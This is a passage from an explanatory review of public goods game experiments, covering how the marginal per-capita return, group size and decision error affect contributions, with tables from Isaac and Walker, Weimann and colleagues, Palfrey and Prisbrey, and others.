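| First study, 3 players | 0.4 and 0.8 | 0.60 | 0.99 |
| First study, 9 players | 0.4 and 0.8 | 0.15 | 0.62 |
| Second study, 3 players | 0.4 and 0.8 | 0.88 | 0.92 |
| Second study, 30 players | 0.04 and 0.08 | 0.30 | 0.47 |

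Gächter and Marino Fages conclude that a higher return raises contributions by making people expect more from others, and that it hardly changes how they want to respond to a given contribution. The second study's results for groups of three fit this explanation well, because contributions rose by about as much as expectations did. The results for groups of nine fit it less well, because contributions rose even though the small rise in expectations could easily be due to chance.

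Results from the tables of conditional contributions are also mixed. Half the participants filled them in under the standard rules, where only one table per group counts. The others used a new version, in which each person's table has a 50% chance of counting, whatever the group size. In groups of three, doubling the return raised the average entry under the standard rules by 0.52 tokens in one study and 0.58 in the other, and both increases were statistically significant. Under the new rules, the average entry did not rise in either study. So whether the return changes people's willingness to match others seems to depend on the rules for which tables count.

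Gächter and Marino Fages also tested whether the return still affected contributions after accounting for people's expectations and their tables. In groups of three, it added between 0.05 and 0.51 tokens, depending on the study and the version of the table, and only the largest of the four estimates was even weakly significant. Much of the return's effect probably comes through expectations, but these data don't rule out a direct effect.

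### Why the experiments disagree

For groups of three, the two studies by Gächter and Marino Fages found rises of 9.9 and 9.2 percentage points when the return went from 0.4 to 0.8. Given their standard errors, either result is compatible with a true effect of only 4 points. Struwe's interval for an unchanged endowment extends up to 5 points. The ranges therefore overlap only at their edges, so chance alone is unlikely to explain the disagreement. Recruitment cannot explain it either, because both teams found participants through Prolific.

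Struwe's comparison is closer to van den Berg's first round than the raw figures suggest. The 30-point rise in that round was between returns of 0.367 and 0.833, and the curve is steep at the lower end, so some of the rise must have occurred before the return reached 0.4, where Struwe's comparison begins.

Struwe and colleagues suggest that people respond to the return mainly when there are later rounds to influence. In a repeated game, people can contribute to signal to the others that cooperating is worthwhile, and this signal is more valuable when joint contributions pay more, but it has no value in a single decision. As support, they cite groups in which beneficiaries could donate to raise the return before the providers decided. The beneficiaries gave enough to raise it to 0.8 in 62 of 80 groups, but the providers, who moved last, did not give significantly more at that return.

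But the beneficiaries had a selfish reason to donate, because doubling the return doubled their own income from whatever the providers gave. Struwe and colleagues cite two studies of the prisoner's dilemma in which people decided only once and still cooperated much more when mutual cooperation paid more. The ordinary contribution in Gächter and Marino Fages's experiments had no later round to influence either. The effect of the return grew over ten rounds, which suggests that future rounds may strengthen it, but people can respond to the return without them.

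People may also respond more to the return when they can compare it with another one. Struwe and colleagues report differences of about 20 points in earlier experiments where the same people faced returns of 0.4 and 0.8 in groups of three. That is twice the difference Gächter and Marino Fages found when each person faced only one return. Comparison cannot be necessary, though, because van den Berg's participants responded to the return even though they also saw only one.

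Not everyone who can compare returns gives more at the higher one. Fischbacher and colleagues had the same people fill in tables for groups with equal returns of 0.4 and for mixed groups with returns of 0.5 and 0.3. About a third of the conditional cooperators did not change their answers. Only around 17% gave more than with equal returns when their own return was high and less when it was low, and another 25% either gave more in both cases or less in both. People were reacting to inequality within the group as well as to their own return, which may be why their answers varied so much.

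The remaining difference is how people prepared before deciding. Van den Berg's participants had two practice rounds. Gächter and Marino Fages's had just filled in a table with their response to each of eleven possible contributions by the others. Struwe's had worked through numerical examples and questions but had not yet made any decisions in the game. Gächter and Marino Fages attribute the disagreement to differences in procedure without saying which, while Struwe and colleagues suspect that filling in the table changes the contribution that follows.

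An experiment could test this by giving people a return of either 0.4 or 0.8 and randomly choosing whether they fill in the table before or after contributing. If only those who filled it in first gave more at 0.8, the return would matter to people who had thought through how others might act, and much less to people deciding for the first time.

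## What people do when the group grows

Whether people in a larger group contribute less depends on what happens to the return as the group grows. Suppose four players have 20 tokens each and the return is 0.75, so the multiplier is 3. Then six more people join with 20 tokens each. If the return stays at 0.75, each contributed token benefits ten people instead of four. The gap grows from 40 to 130 tokens per player, and a contributor still loses 0.25 on each token. If the multiplier stays at 3, ten people split the three tokens that each contributed token produces, so the return falls to 0.30. The gap stays at 40 tokens, but a contributor now loses 0.70 on each token.

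Street lighting resembles the first case, because a lamp shines just as brightly when another resident moves in. A bonus that colleagues earn together and split equally resembles the second. Selfish players contribute nothing in either case. A fixed multiplier above 1 keeps the return above 1/n as the group grows, so the game stays in the dilemma range.

*The Logic of Collective Action Revisited*, by Weimann, Brosig-Koch and colleagues, quotes Olson's best-known claim, that "the larger the group, the less it will further its common interest". It restates his argument as one about the effect of each contribution rather than group size itself. In a large group, one person's contribution usually makes a barely noticeable difference to anyone else, yet costs the contributor as much as it would in a small one. So m is close to zero, as it would be if more and more people shared a fixed total benefit.

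Olson thought that even unselfish people would give up in this situation, and compared anyone who persisted to a man holding back a flood with a pail. The simple model of altruism does not support him. With a multiplier of 2, an altruist must value another player's token at 0.33 of their own to contribute in a group of four and at 0.49 in a group of 100, and the threshold never exceeds 0.5. Olson's argument holds only if people disregard benefits too small for anyone to notice, however many others receive them.

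### From four players to 100

Isaac and Walker (1988), in *Group Size Effects in Public Goods Provision*, ran groups of 4 and 10 at returns of 0.30 and 0.75. Their design allows both comparisons, because 4 players at 0.75 and 10 players at 0.30 have the same multiplier. Isaac and colleagues extended it in 1994 to groups of 40 and 100, in 87 experiments with 1,908 participants. Nosenzo, Quercia and Sefton (2013), in *Cooperation in Small Groups*, later reanalysed both sets of results and added an experiment of their own, with groups as small as two. Average contributions over all ten rounds, as a percentage of the endowment, were:

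| Experiment | Return | 2 players | 3 | 4 | 8 | 10 | 40 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Isaac and Walker | 0.30 | | | 13 | | 29 | | |
| Isaac and colleagues | 0.30 | | | 18 | | 26 | 44 | 40 |
| Nosenzo and colleagues | 0.30 | | | 11 | 23 | | | |
| Isaac and Walker | 0.75 | | | 50 | | 46 | | |
| Isaac and colleagues | 0.75 | | | 43 | | 44 | 39 | 38 |
| Nosenzo and colleagues | 0.75 | 72 | 55 | 65 | 49 | | | |

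When the multiplier stayed at 3, Isaac and Walker's larger groups gave much less than the smaller ones, 29% compared with 50%. When the return stayed at 0.75, group size made little difference. But when it stayed at 0.30, groups of ten gave more than twice as much as groups of four, and Nosenzo and colleagues found this difference statistically significant even when they counted each group as a single observation. Isaac and Walker concluded that larger groups do worse if the return falls, and that group size alone has no effect. The result at 0.30 shows that the second conclusion is too strong.

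The 1994 experiments added evidence that group size has a positive effect on giving at the lower return. Groups of 40 gave significantly more than groups of 4 and groups of 10. Groups of 100 also gave significantly more than groups of 4, but their difference from groups of 10 was significant only by a weaker standard. At a return of 0.75, no two group sizes differed significantly.

In the large groups, the return also seemed to stop affecting contributions. Groups of 40 gave 44% at a return of 0.30 and 39% at 0.75. Isaac and colleagues explained this with the cost-to-benefit ratio, q. Raising the return from 0.30 to 0.75 lowers q from 0.78 to 0.11 in a group of four, but only from 0.06 to 0.01 in a group of 40. If people respond to q, the return should affect contributions in large groups too when it is low enough to make q large.

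They tested this with groups of 40 at a return of 0.03, where q is 0.83. Contributions declined steeply, as predicted. In the one such group that played for cash, contributions fell to about 5% by the fifth round and to zero in the last round.

These groups had the same multiplier, 1.2, as groups of four at 0.30, and the researchers describe their contributions as similarly low. Groups of 40 at 0.75 and groups of 100 at 0.30 also share a multiplier, 30, and contributed 39% and 40%. So larger groups did not always contribute less when the multiplier was the same. The clear drop was at a multiplier of 3, where groups of 10 contributed less than groups of 4.

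### Missed rounds

Most of the 1994 groups played for course credit over several days or weeks. If a student missed a round, the computer contributed none of that student's tokens, so absence counted as free riding. In the later rounds, 35–45% of students in groups of 100 missed their turn, whether the return was 0.30 or 0.75. In groups of four, the share who missed their turn reached about 60% at a return of 0.30 and 40% at 0.75.

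Some of the low contributions in small groups at 0.30 therefore came from people who made no decision that round. The data don't show whether they stayed away because cooperating did not seem worth the trip to a computer or because they forgot.

Isaac and colleagues also ran three cash experiments with 40 people at a return of 0.30, linking laboratories at two universities so that everyone decided in one session. These groups gave even more than the credit groups. Isaac and Walker's small groups had also played for cash in a single session, and gave only 13% and 29%. Missed rounds alone are therefore unlikely to explain the effect of group size at this return, although the people in one of the three cash groups had already played in the other two.

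### Two effects that pull in opposite directions

In *Group size and the (in)efficiency of pure public good provision*, Diederich, Goeschl and Waichman (2016) recruited 1,110 people from the general population to play online in groups of 10, 40 or 100. The return was 0.3. Groups of 100 were 10% more efficient than groups of 10, and groups of 40 were 6% more efficient. Contributions began at similar levels in all group sizes but fell more slowly in the larger groups. The share of people giving nothing did not change with group size, but those who gave something gave more in larger groups.

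Larger groups did better, although participants believed they would contain more free riders. This belief should make conditional cooperators give less, so optimism about others cannot explain the result. Altruism could explain it, because each token helps more people in a larger group.

Nosenzo and colleagues studied 364 students at the University of Nottingham, who stayed in the same group for ten rounds and saw what each member gave. At a return of 0.3, groups of eight contributed about twice as much as groups of four. The difference was already present in the first round, when groups of eight gave 52% and groups of four gave 40%, but it had almost vanished by the last, when both gave less than 3%. Larger groups gave more at this return in both studies, but the timing of the difference varied.

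At a return of 0.75, larger groups generally contributed less. Groups of every size began by contributing between 71% and 77%, but contributions fell faster in larger groups. Over the ten rounds, pairs averaged 72% and groups of eight averaged 49%. Groups of four gave more than groups of three, but that difference could easily be chance.

One possible reason is that a single free rider can discourage a group of conditional cooperators. If one person in five never contributes, a randomly chosen pair contains at least one free rider 36% of the time, and a group of eight 83% of the time. Members of a small group may also expect their own free riding to have more influence on what the others do next.

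Nosenzo and colleagues suggest that the harm from such effects is easier to see when contributions start high, and the added benefit to others is easier to see when contributions start low. The idea that size can do harm is supported by prisoner's dilemma experiments from the 1970s, in which cooperation fell as groups grew even though the private cost of cooperating and the total benefit stayed the same. A linear public goods game cannot keep both constant as the group grows, because the cost depends on m and the total benefit on nm.

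The decline at 0.75 does not appear in every experiment. In one by Jeffrey Carpenter, which Nosenzo and colleagues also reanalysed, groups of ten gave 70% at that return and groups of five gave 50%. Carpenter formed new groups every round, so no group lasted long enough for cooperation to unravel within it. His treatments had only 13 independent sets of participants in total, and the difference is significant in some tests but not in others.

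### Large groups with very small returns

These experiments provide little evidence about Olson's case, in which the return is close to zero. Experiments with small groups cannot test it, because four players face a dilemma only if the return exceeds 0.25.

Weimann and colleagues linked laboratories in Bonn, Essen, Göttingen and Magdeburg to form groups of up to 100 people. A silent video feed of the other laboratories let participants see that the rest of their group existed. The 5,160 participants each attended one session, played ten rounds in a fixed group and were paid in cash. Linking the laboratories did not seem to affect behaviour. Groups of eight gave 26.9% when their members were spread over four sites and 26.1% when they were all at one site.

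The researchers ran eight groups for each of 13 combinations of size and return. Nine of the 16 groups of 100 were short of people, the smallest having 89. Average contributions over all rounds, in percent, were:

| Players | m = 0.02 | m = 0.04 | m = 0.06 | m = 0.12 | m = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | | | | | 26.9 |
| 20 | | | 12.0 | | |
| 30 | | 10.3 | 19.5 | 25.6 | |
| 40 | | 15.5 | 19.0 | 30.6 | |
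| 60 | 11.1 | 20.2 | 26.0 | | |
| 100 | 13.4 | 22.8 | | | |

In each column, the return stays fixed as the group grows, and contributions nearly always rise. Weimann and colleagues call the effect of size moderate, but they base this on groups of 60 and 100. At a return of 0.04, contributions more than double when the group grows from 30 players to 100.

The table also shows that between 20 and 60 players, the number of people sharing a given total benefit hardly affected contributions. With a multiplier of 1.2, groups of 20, 30 and 60 gave 12.0%, 10.3% and 11.1%. With 2.4, groups of 40 and 60 gave 19.0% and 20.2%, and with 3.6, groups of 30 and 60 gave 25.6% and 26.0%. Group size did matter over a wider range. Groups of 100 at a return of 0.02 gave half as much as groups of 8 at a return of 0.25, although both have a multiplier of 2.

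Weimann and colleagues conclude that their results contradict Olson, because large groups with tiny returns did contribute. They tested his claim with four combinations of group size and return. In the most favourable one, groups of 100 at a return of 0.04 gave 22.8%, which was not significantly less than the groups of eight. Groups of 60 at either return, and groups of 100 at 0.02, did give significantly less. By the last round, contributions in all four combinations had fallen to between 2.8% and 7.7%.

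First-round contributions in these four combinations were between 26% and 39%, which refutes the idea that cooperation in large groups fails from the start. But the only comparison between a small group and a very large one at the same multiplier supports Olson's claim that a larger group achieves less.

Part of the decline seems to come from seeing how little others give. In the 2014 version of the project, Weimann and colleagues describe 30 people who played at a return of 0.06 without learning what the others contributed. Their contributions fell from 32% to 17%, compared with a fall from 40% to 5% in groups that received the usual information. This was a single session, but it suggests that some of the decline happens even without that information.

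### Which measure predicts contributions best

Weimann and colleagues argue that contributions in groups of different sizes depend on the MPCR distance, d = m − 1/n. Their simplest evidence is a comparison between groups of 100 at a return of 0.02 and groups of 20 at 0.06, which both have a distance of 0.01. The large groups gave 13.4% and the small ones 12.0%, although the gap was 120 cents per player in the large groups and 24 cents in the small ones.

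The match is weaker in the first round, when the large groups gave 32.1% and the small ones 25.3%, a difference of about twice its standard error. The first-round gap matters because the researchers' explanation is about how people see the game before they know how others will behave. Other pairs in the table fit the multiplier better than d. Groups of 30 at 0.12 have twice the distance of groups of 60 at 0.06, yet they gave almost the same amount.

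In a broader test, the researchers compared five possible predictors of contributions: n, m, d, nm and the size of the smallest profitable subgroup as a percentage of the full group. They tried each one alone, with its square, and with terms that let the relationship change where d equals 1/n. They made 12 comparisons to find the version that fitted best, using two kinds of regression on first-round, last-round and average contributions, for both individuals and groups.

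Two of these predictors, nm and the smallest profitable share of the group, are closely related. Cooperation pays for the contributors once their number reaches 1/m, which is a share 1/(nm) of the group. Because this share is the inverse of nm, both predictors rank games the same way, apart from rounding to whole people. A regression can therefore distinguish them only by the shapes of their relationships with contributions.

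Of the twelve comparisons, the distance together with its square fitted best in eight, all for average or last-round contributions. The smallest profitable group fitted best in two, and the distance with the terms for a change at 1/n fitted best in the other two. The multiplier nm never fitted best. For individuals' first-round contributions, the smallest profitable group fitted best.

Weimann and colleagues also report how much of the variation in the 104 groups' average contributions each predictor explains:

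| Predictor | Alone | With its square |
|---|---|---|
| Group size, n | 0.9% | 1.0% |
| Return, m | 28.5% | 41.6% |
| Multiplier, nm | 49.7% | 51.5% |
| Smallest profitable group, as a share | 52.4% | 52.7% |
| MPCR distance, d | 49.4% | 63.0% |

With only a linear term, the distance explains contributions no better than the multiplier does. It does better when its square is added, because the curve can then rise steeply at small distances and level off. The researchers proposed this shape before running the second series of experiments, but the regressions also include the first series, which they got the idea from.

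The fitted curve cannot describe games outside the tested range. It peaks at a distance of about 0.09 and then turns down. For four players at a return of 0.5, where the distance is 0.25, it gives a contribution of minus 36%. Even a curve that levelled off instead would not easily explain the 1994 results. At a return of 0.30, increasing the group from 10 to 40 players raised contributions from 26% to 44%, although the distance was already 0.20 with 10 players. A rising distance also cannot explain why larger groups in Nottingham contributed less at a return of 0.75.

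Weimann and colleagues did not test q, the ratio that had led to a successful prediction in 1994. Across the 13 averages in their table, a straight line in q accounts for about 80% of the variation. A straight line in d accounts for 72%, and a curve that adds d squared accounts for 92%. Thirteen averages are too few to justify preferring q to d, but these figures are a reason to test both.

### Is the benefit of cooperating more obvious?

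The researchers interpret d as a measure of salience, by which they mean how obvious the benefit of cooperating is. But they didn't ask participants whether they had noticed the benefit or thought that others had. They varied n and m, which change the benefit itself as well as how easy it is to see. d is also the average member's net gain from one contributed token, so people who care about that gain might respond to it regardless of how obvious it is.

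The instructions do not single out d either. Participants in groups of 100 with a return of 0.02 learned their group's size, the return, and the total the group would receive for each cent contributed (2 cents, which is the multiplier). They would have had to calculate d themselves by subtracting one hundredth from the return.

A better test would keep n and m fixed and make the benefit more obvious. Isaac and colleagues had run a similar test in groups of ten at a return of 0.30, giving players a written statement of which choices would earn the most for the group and for an individual. Contributions over ten rounds did not differ significantly from those of earlier groups without the statement. However, only three groups received it. The distance was also already 0.20, so Weimann and colleagues could reply that the benefit was obvious without the statement. The same experiment at a distance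 of 0.01 would be more informative.

### Reindeer herders in Norway

Outside the laboratory, group size and return often change together. *Smaller Saami Herding Groups Cooperate More in a Public Goods Experiment* (Thomas, Næss and colleagues, 2016) reports a study of real herding groups, called siidas, in northern Norway. Thirty licensed herd owners from nine siidas each received vouchers for five litres of petrol and could donate any amount to a common pot. The researchers multiplied the pot by 1.5 and divided it equally.

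With this fixed multiplier, full cooperation would give everyone 7.5 litres in a group of any size, a gain of 2.5. But the return is 0.5 in a group of three and 0.05 among all 30 players. Each herder played once with the whole district and once with their own siida. The median donation was nothing to the district and three litres to the siida. (Thomas and colleagues give the district's return as 0.02, which would be correct for 75 recipients.)

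Herders from smaller siidas donated more, by about 0.08 litres for each person fewer. They may have been responding to the higher return, but donations significantly followed the return only when it was calculated from everyone in the siida, including people who could not receive any petrol. Only licence owners could play and share the pot, and donations did not significantly follow the return calculated from the number of licence owners or from the number who took part. Without the three players from the smallest siida, the effect shrank by a third and was no longer significant.

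If size mattered, it may have been because people in small siidas know and trust one another more, as Thomas and colleagues suggest. The herders' reasons for giving nothing to the district also had little to do with the return. Of the 18 who gave nothing, 13 said they had no relationship with the district as a whole and were unlikely to get anything back.

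## Telling cooperation from error

Players may contribute by mistake rather than to help others. In the dilemma range, a selfish player's best choice is to contribute zero, which is also the minimum. A selfish player who misreads the payoffs, miscalculates or picks a number at random can therefore err only by contributing too much, and the contribution alone doesn't distinguish that error from generosity.

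Mistakes could also explain why contributions rise with the return. A selfish player who contributes all 20 tokens by mistake loses 14 of them at a return of 0.3, 5 at 0.75 and only 0.2 at 0.99. If people are less careful when a mistake loses them less, they will contribute more as the return approaches 1, whether or not they care about anyone else.

### Error without altruism

Anderson, Goeree and Holt (1998), in *A theoretical analysis of altruism and decision error in public goods games*, put this idea into a formula. Their players can choose any contribution, but the more a choice costs them, the less likely they are to make it. Contributing g tokens costs a selfish player (1 − m)g, and the probability of choosing g is proportional to

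exp(−(1 − m)g / μ).

The number μ measures error, in the same units as earnings. When μ is close to zero, players nearly always keep everything. When it is very large, they are about equally likely to choose any contribution. Economists call this a logit model. It does not distinguish between errors from confusion, bad arithmetic or temporary preferences that the experimenter cannot observe.

If g can take any value between 0 and the endowment e, the average share of the endowment contributed is

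1/x − 1/(exp(x) − 1), where x = (1 − m)e / μ.

With 20 tokens and μ = 2, selfish players contribute as follows:

| Return, m | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.9 | 1 | 1.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average contribution | 14% | 19% | 31% | 42% | 50% | 69% |

Contributions more than double as the return rises from 0.3 to 0.75, although nobody in this population cares about anyone else. A rise in contributions with the return is therefore not, by itself, evidence of altruism.

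Group size does not appear in the formula because the others' contributions add the same amount to a player's earnings whatever g the player chooses, and so cancel out. Error of this kind therefore cannot explain why groups of 40 gave more than groups of four at a return of 0.30, or why people who expect more from others give more themselves.

Error also cannot raise average contributions above half the endowment while m is below 1, because smaller contributions are always more likely than larger ones. The pairs in Nottingham who gave 72% at a return of 0.75 must have had some other reason. When the average is below 50%, it is not enough on its own to distinguish cooperation from error.

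### Altruism and error together

Anderson and colleagues add altruism by replacing the private cost, 1 − m, with 1 − m − a × m(n − 1), where *a* is the weight on each other player's earnings. As *a* rises past the cost-to-benefit ratio q, an altruist who makes no errors switches from contributing nothing to contributing everything, whereas with error average contributions rise smoothly and reach 50% when *a* equals q.

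They estimated both numbers from the last five rounds of Isaac and Walker's experiments and of the cash experiments with groups of 40. The best estimates were a weight of 0.067 and an error of 2.6 cents, with a kept token worth one cent. When they also allowed for warm glow, its estimated value was negative and not statistically significant.

At a return of 0.30, the formula with these estimates gives the following averages. The last column uses the same error but sets the altruism weight to zero.

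| Group size | Tokens each | Observed | Error and altruism | Error alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 62 | 6% | 7% | 6% |
| 10 | 25 | 23% | 19% | 15% |
| 40 | 50 | 58% | 63% | 7% |

Error alone makes groups of ten contribute more than twice as much as groups of four, but only because the groups of ten had fewer tokens, so a mistake of a given size in cents was a larger share of their endowment. The difference in endowment may therefore explain some of the apparent effect of group size between 4 and 10 players. It cannot explain the jump at 40 players, which is the best evidence for altruism in these data.

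The model's predictions are less accurate at a return of 0.75. The same estimates imply that groups of ten should give 56% and groups of four 42%, but the actual groups showed no such difference. When Anderson and colleagues used only the data from that return, they found no evidence of altruism.

### Returns that change every round

In a standard experiment, each person faces only one return, so a researcher cannot tell a generous player from a careless one. Palfrey and Prisbrey (1993), in *Anomalous Behavior in Linear Public Goods Experiments*, gave each player a new private value for a kept token in every round, drawn at random from 1 to 20. A contributed token paid each of the four group members a fixed 3, 6, 10 or 15. With a payment of 6, a player whose kept token was worth 8 had a return of 0.75, and a player whose kept token was worth 4 had a return of 1.5. The second player should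 contribute even if selfish, so keeping a token could be a mistake as well as contributing one.

The researchers assumed that each person has a cutoff and contributes a token when the value of keeping it, divided by the payment they would get from the pool for contributing it, is below that cutoff. This ratio is 1/m. A selfish player's cutoff is 1, and an altruist's is higher. For each person, the researchers found the cutoff that misclassified the fewest choices and counted those choices as errors.

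The selfish cutoff fitted best in 56% of the 256 ten-round records. This percentage is biased somewhat toward selfishness, because the researchers broke ties between cutoffs by choosing the one closest to 1. The best single cutoff for everyone was 1.1, which means contributing when the return is above about 0.91, and it misclassified 12.5% of choices. People contributed 96% of the time when contributing was the selfish choice, which suggests a background error rate of around 4%.

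A different statistical method gives a higher estimate of generosity from the same data. Assuming that everyone shares one cutoff, with random variation around it, gives an estimated cutoff of 1.64 for people new to a set of payoffs and 1.40 for people with experience of them, equivalent to returns of 0.61 and 0.71. The estimate of altruism therefore depends a good deal on how one models the errors.

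Palfrey and Prisbrey (1996), in *Altruism, reputation and noise in linear public goods experiments*, repeated the design with 48 students in Barcelona. The best common cutoff was exactly 1. Individual cutoffs were spread almost evenly around the selfish one, with about as many spiteful players as altruistic ones. Palfrey and Prisbrey concluded that random variation and a few altruists explain most apparent over-contribution. When they excluded decisions in which contributing was the selfish choice, contributions in the remaining decisions were about as high as in standard experiments. Standard experiments don't include the excluded kind of decision, so the only errors possible in them are contributions that look altruistic.

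The same data show people learning. They gave about 40% of their tokens in both the first five rounds and the last five, but their choices became more accurate. They contributed less often when it cost them money and more often when it earned them money, and the two changes cancelled out. In a standard game, only the first change can occur, and it appears as a decline in cooperation.

These results are hard to carry over to the standard game. In 1993 Palfrey and Prisbrey also ran a session in which everyone had the same known return of 0.30 throughout. With their own procedures and participants, they got the familiar high contributions in early rounds, followed by a steep decline. Changing the returns every round, which was meant to measure behaviour, had evidently also changed it. They wondered whether private token values had hidden generosity, since others could not tell whether a contribution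 was selfish, but contributions did not rise when they revealed everyone's values. They could not fully explain the difference.

### Separating the cost from the benefit

Varying a single return also does little to show which kind of generosity people have. A later analysis by Palfrey and Prisbrey found warm glow but no altruism. Anderson and colleagues replied that their estimate, which includes altruism but no warm glow, would predict a different choice for only a few of the possible token values.

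Goeree and colleagues ran ten treatments that are better suited to telling cooperation from error. They gave each of 32 students 25 tokens per treatment, with no feedback between treatments, and paid them for one treatment chosen by a die roll. Students were in groups of two or four. A kept token was worth 5 cents. A contributed token returned 2 or 4 cents to the contributor, a net cost of 3 or 1 cents, and gave each other group member between 2 and 12 cents.

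They fitted the same kind of logit model and estimated a weight of 0.10 on others' earnings and an error of 19 cents. Average contributions, in tokens, appear below next to the model's predictions with and without altruism.

| Group size | Cost to contributor (cents) | Gain to each other member (cents) | Observed | Error alone | Error and altruism |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 6 | 7.7 | 5.4 | 6.4 |
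| 4 | 3 | 2 | 4.9 | 5.4 | 6.4 |
| 4 | 3 | 6 | 10.5 | 5.4 | 9.1 |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 6.7 | 9.6 | 10.2 |
| 2 | 1 | 4 | 12.4 | 9.6 | 10.7 |
| 2 | 1 | 6 | 11.7 | 9.6 | 11.3 |
| 2 | 1 | 12 | 14.5 | 9.6 | 13.1 |
| 4 | 1 | 2 | 10.7 | 9.6 | 11.3 |
| 4 | 1 | 4 | 10.6 | 9.6 | 13.1 |
| 4 | 1 | 6 | 14.3 | 9.6 | 14.8 |

Across treatments with a private cost of 1 cent, average contributions ranged from 6.7 to 14.5 tokens and generally rose with how much the others gained. Error alone would produce the same average contribution in all of these treatments. A model with warm glow instead of altruism fitted the data worse, and when the researchers included both, warm glow was not statistically significant.

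The model does not give a single figure for the share of contributions that comes from altruism. People contributed 10.4 tokens on average. If we remove the altruism from the model and keep the error, players still contribute 8.4 tokens, or 80% of the actual average. If we remove the error and keep the altruism, they contribute everything in three treatments and nothing in the other seven, an average of 7.5 tokens, or 72%. The two shares add up to far more than 100% because altruism or error alone would produce much of the giving.

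Goeree and colleagues interpret the strong response to the private cost as a sign of error. The response alone doesn't establish this, because if altruists differ in how much they care about others, more of them will be willing to pay the cost as it falls. When the researchers allowed for such differences in a further model, the estimated error barely changed, from 19 cents to 17. The individual altruism weights ranged from −0.5 to 0.45, excluding three people who never contributed.

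### Reading a contribution curve as a distribution of altruism

If nobody makes mistakes and people differ only in the weight they place on others, everyone whose weight exceeds q contributes everything and everyone else contributes nothing. The average contribution at a given return is then the share of people whose weight exceeds q at that return, so plotting the average contribution over many returns traces out the distribution of weights.

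In Van den Berg and colleagues' study, groups of three gave 38% in the first round at the lowest return, where q is 0.86, and 68% at the highest, where q is 0.10. On this reading, 38% of people value another player's token at more than 0.86 of their own, 30% value it at between 0.10 and 0.86, and 32% value it at less than 0.10.

Error can make these conclusions wrong. The selfish players with μ = 2 put zero weight on others, yet they give 14% at a return of 0.3 and 31% at 0.75. In groups of four, q is 0.78 and 0.11 at those returns, so someone who ignored error would conclude that 14% of these players care about others almost as much as about themselves and that another 17% care to some degree.

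Error also distorts the other end of the curve. Strong altruists who sometimes make mistakes contribute less than their full endowment, so they look like a mixture of altruists and selfish people. Error generally pulls average contributions towards half the endowment, which makes a population look more varied than it is. Expectations cause a further problem, since conditional cooperators may give nothing at a low return because they expect the others to give little.

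One remedy is to also measure contributions at returns above m = 1. Selfish players, altruists and people who enjoy giving should all contribute everything there, so whatever they hold back gives a separate measure of error. In the logit model, selfish players hold back 31% at a return of 1.25, the same share they give at 0.75.

### When contributing is the selfish choice

People do hold back, sometimes a great deal. Palfrey and Prisbrey report that in experiments by Saijo and Yamaguchi, groups of seven gave 27% of their tokens at a return of about 0.70 and only 58% at about 1.43.

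The logit model of selfish players cannot easily produce both figures. If a kept token is worth the same in both games, the amount of error that yields 27% at the lower return implies about 79% at the higher one. Adding altruism makes the fit worse, because altruists have more reason to contribute at a return of 1.43. A slight dislike of others' earnings, with a weight of about −0.03 on each of the other six players, reproduces both averages when combined with some error. This shows how little spite would be needed, but it is hardly proof of spite, because two free parameters can fit almost any two numbers.

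At a return of 1.43, contributing a token earns a player a net 0.43 and every other member 1.43, so a player who wants to finish ahead of the group does better by keeping it. Saijo and Nakamura called this the "spite dilemma".

Palfrey and Prisbrey did not find this in their own experiment, where 96% of participants' choices followed self-interest at returns above 1. They note that the Japanese groups were larger, played by hand instead of on computers, received different instructions and had 20 seconds for each decision. They found none of these differences a satisfactory explanation, and they were sceptical of a cultural one.

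In *Resistance to extreme strategies, rather than prosocial preferences, can explain human cooperation in public goods games*, Kümmerli, Burton-Chellew and colleagues (2010) also made full contribution the selfish choice. People contributed more than in an ordinary game, but not everything. The researchers argue that neither selfishness nor concern for others can explain this, and that people may avoid extremes, which would produce contributions in the ordinary game too. Palfrey and Prisbrey's American data count against a general reluctance to choose extremes, because their participants split their tokens much less often than people in standard experiments, and almost never when contributing was the selfish choice.

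### Playing with computers

Another way to isolate error is to remove the people who could benefit from a contribution. *Cooperation in Public-Goods Experiments* (Andreoni, 1995), the first attempt to separate kindness from confusion, did this indirectly by paying players according to their rank. The player who contributed least earned 95 cents, the next 87 cents, and so on. Because the group's total was fixed, contributing could not make the group better off, so Andreoni treated the remaining contributions as confusion. He concluded that kindness and confusion mattered about equally, though many contributions in the later rounds could have come from either.

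In *Revisiting Kindness and Confusion in Public Goods Experiments*, Houser and Kurzban (2002) replaced some students' partners with computers. At a return of 0.5, 20 students played ten rounds in ordinary groups of four, and another 32 each played with three computers. The second group knew that their partners were computers and that the computers' contributions were fixed in advance, and they knew the amounts for each round. They still gave 28.6% of their tokens, compared with 52.8% in the human groups. Houser and Kurzban therefore attributed 54% of all contributions to confusion.

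Over the ten rounds, contributions fell from 46% to 14% of the endowment with computers and from 62% to 51% with humans. Houser and Kurzban conclude that declining confusion can explain the whole decline in the human groups. But contributions fell by 32 points with computers and only 11 with humans. If confusion is the same in both conditions, as they assume, then giving from social motives must have grown from 16% of the endowment in the first round to 37% in the last. That would be strange, because cooperation usually declines in this game. Chance may be responsible, since there were only five human groups and they cooperated unusually well. People may also learn faster when they know their partners' contributions in advance.

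Experiments with computer partners also cast doubt on the tables of conditional contributions. Burton-Chellew, El Mouden and West (2016), in *Conditional cooperation and confusion in public-goods experiments*, had people fill in such tables for games with computers. The participants divided into the same types as in games with humans, and about half looked like conditional cooperators. They are unlikely to have been motivated by fairness towards a computer, and some may have thought that matching a high contribution would earn them the most.

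*Self-interested learning is more important than fair-minded conditional cooperation in public-goods games* (Burton-Chellew and Guérin, 2022) reports a larger experiment with 616 people, in which 82% contributed something to a group of computers and the average contribution was 41% of the endowment. The experiment also varied what people in human groups learned after each round. Contributions fell most when people could see their own earnings, whether or not they could also see what the others had given. This fits selfish players learning that contributing loses money better than it fits cooperators losing faith in their partners.

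Learning of this kind would also depend on the return. At a return of 0.4, a contributed coin costs its owner 0.6, and each coin from someone else adds 0.4. At 0.8, a contributed coin costs only 0.2 and each coin from someone else adds 0.8, so changes in the others' contributions easily hide the loss. *The Black Box as a Control for Payoff-Based Learning in Economic Games* (2022) tested this with people who entered 0 to 20 coins into a "black box" and saw what came back, without knowing that they were playing a game with others. In groups of three with a return of 0.4, the average after 16 rounds was 3.0 coins when the hidden players were human and 4.7 when they were computers, a difference that chance could easily produce. At a return of 0.8, people were still entering about half their coins.

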